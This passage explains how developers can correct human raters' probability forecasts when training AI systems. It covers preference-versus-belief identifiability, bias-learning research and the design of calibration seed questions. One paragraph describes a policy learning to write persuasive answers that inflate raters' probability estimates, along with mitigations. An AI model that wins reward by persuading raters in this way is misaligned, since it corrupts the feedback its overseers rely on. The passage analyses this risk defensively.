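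Other comparisons might help, but only with further assumptions. A rater who likes high numbers would favour 80% for "the bill will pass" and 40% for "the bill will fail", which add up to 120%. This total would reveal the preference if the developer could assume that the rater's beliefs add up to 100%, but people's beliefs often don't. A rater who likes confidence in either direction would favour 80% and 20%, which add up to 100%, so the comparison wouldn't reveal that preference.

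Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split behaviour into what an agent wants and how it turns wants into actions, and many combinations of the two fit any given behaviour. For example, a perfect chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. Observers therefore need assumptions about people that they can't get from behaviour alone.

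The bias–noise–information model has the same gap. Satopää and colleagues can separate bias, noise and information only by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If forecasters knew about these errors and corrected for them, their forecasts would look just like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data. In small grid worlds, they simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. One version of the program was also given the agent's goals for some tasks. Another relied on the assumption that the agent was close to rational. Learning the bias sometimes worked better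 than assuming the wrong one, but the network's imprecision outweighed this benefit. The researchers recommend combining data with existing knowledge of human biases.

### What seed questions can settle

Seed questions serve as the tasks with known goals. The cleanest kind states the chance outright. If an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, a rater who understands the question believes the chance of drawing red is 70%. If that rater still prefers a forecast of 80%, the extra 10 points reflect the rater's taste in forecasts.

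Resolved events give less precise evidence because nobody knows their true chances, but developers can still use them to measure a rater's total error. If a rater prefers a forecast of 80% on many questions, and 70% of those events happen, the preferred forecast is 10 points too high on average. The developer can subtract 10 points on those questions without knowing how much of the error comes from the rater's beliefs rather than taste.

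When the developer extends the correction to other probabilities, the right adjustment again depends on the type of error. If the error is a taste for confidence with λ = 0.2, a 60% favourite should become 50% and a 99% favourite should become 89%. If the error is a distorted belief that follows the log-odds line with a slope of 0.61, they should become 56% and 94%. Seed questions therefore need to cover the whole range of probabilities.

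The seed questions also need to be about as difficult as the later questions. Suppose the developer fits the slope of 0.5 on hard seed questions, where events the rater gives a 90% chance happen 75% of the time. On easier questions, events the same rater gives 90% might happen 90% of the time, and the correction would make the forecasts underconfident by 15 points. If the seed questions were easy and the later ones hard, the correction would leave most of the overconfidence in place.

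Training can make later ratings differ from those in the seed test. If raters read the policy's answers before giving a probability, training rewards persuasive answers, and the policy's answers drift away from those that raters saw during the seed test. Suppose a more persuasive answer raises a rater's estimate from 90% to 95%. With a slope of 0.5, the corrected estimate still rises from 75% to 81%, so the correction weakens the reward for persuasion but doesn't remove it. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding the policy's answers from raters, and they can catch other changes by mixing fresh seed questions into every batch.

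Raters' forecasts can't be checked against outcomes when questions never resolve or resolve too late. A developer can measure how raters err about next month's bills and use that to correct their forecasts for 2050, but must assume that raters err in the same way about both.
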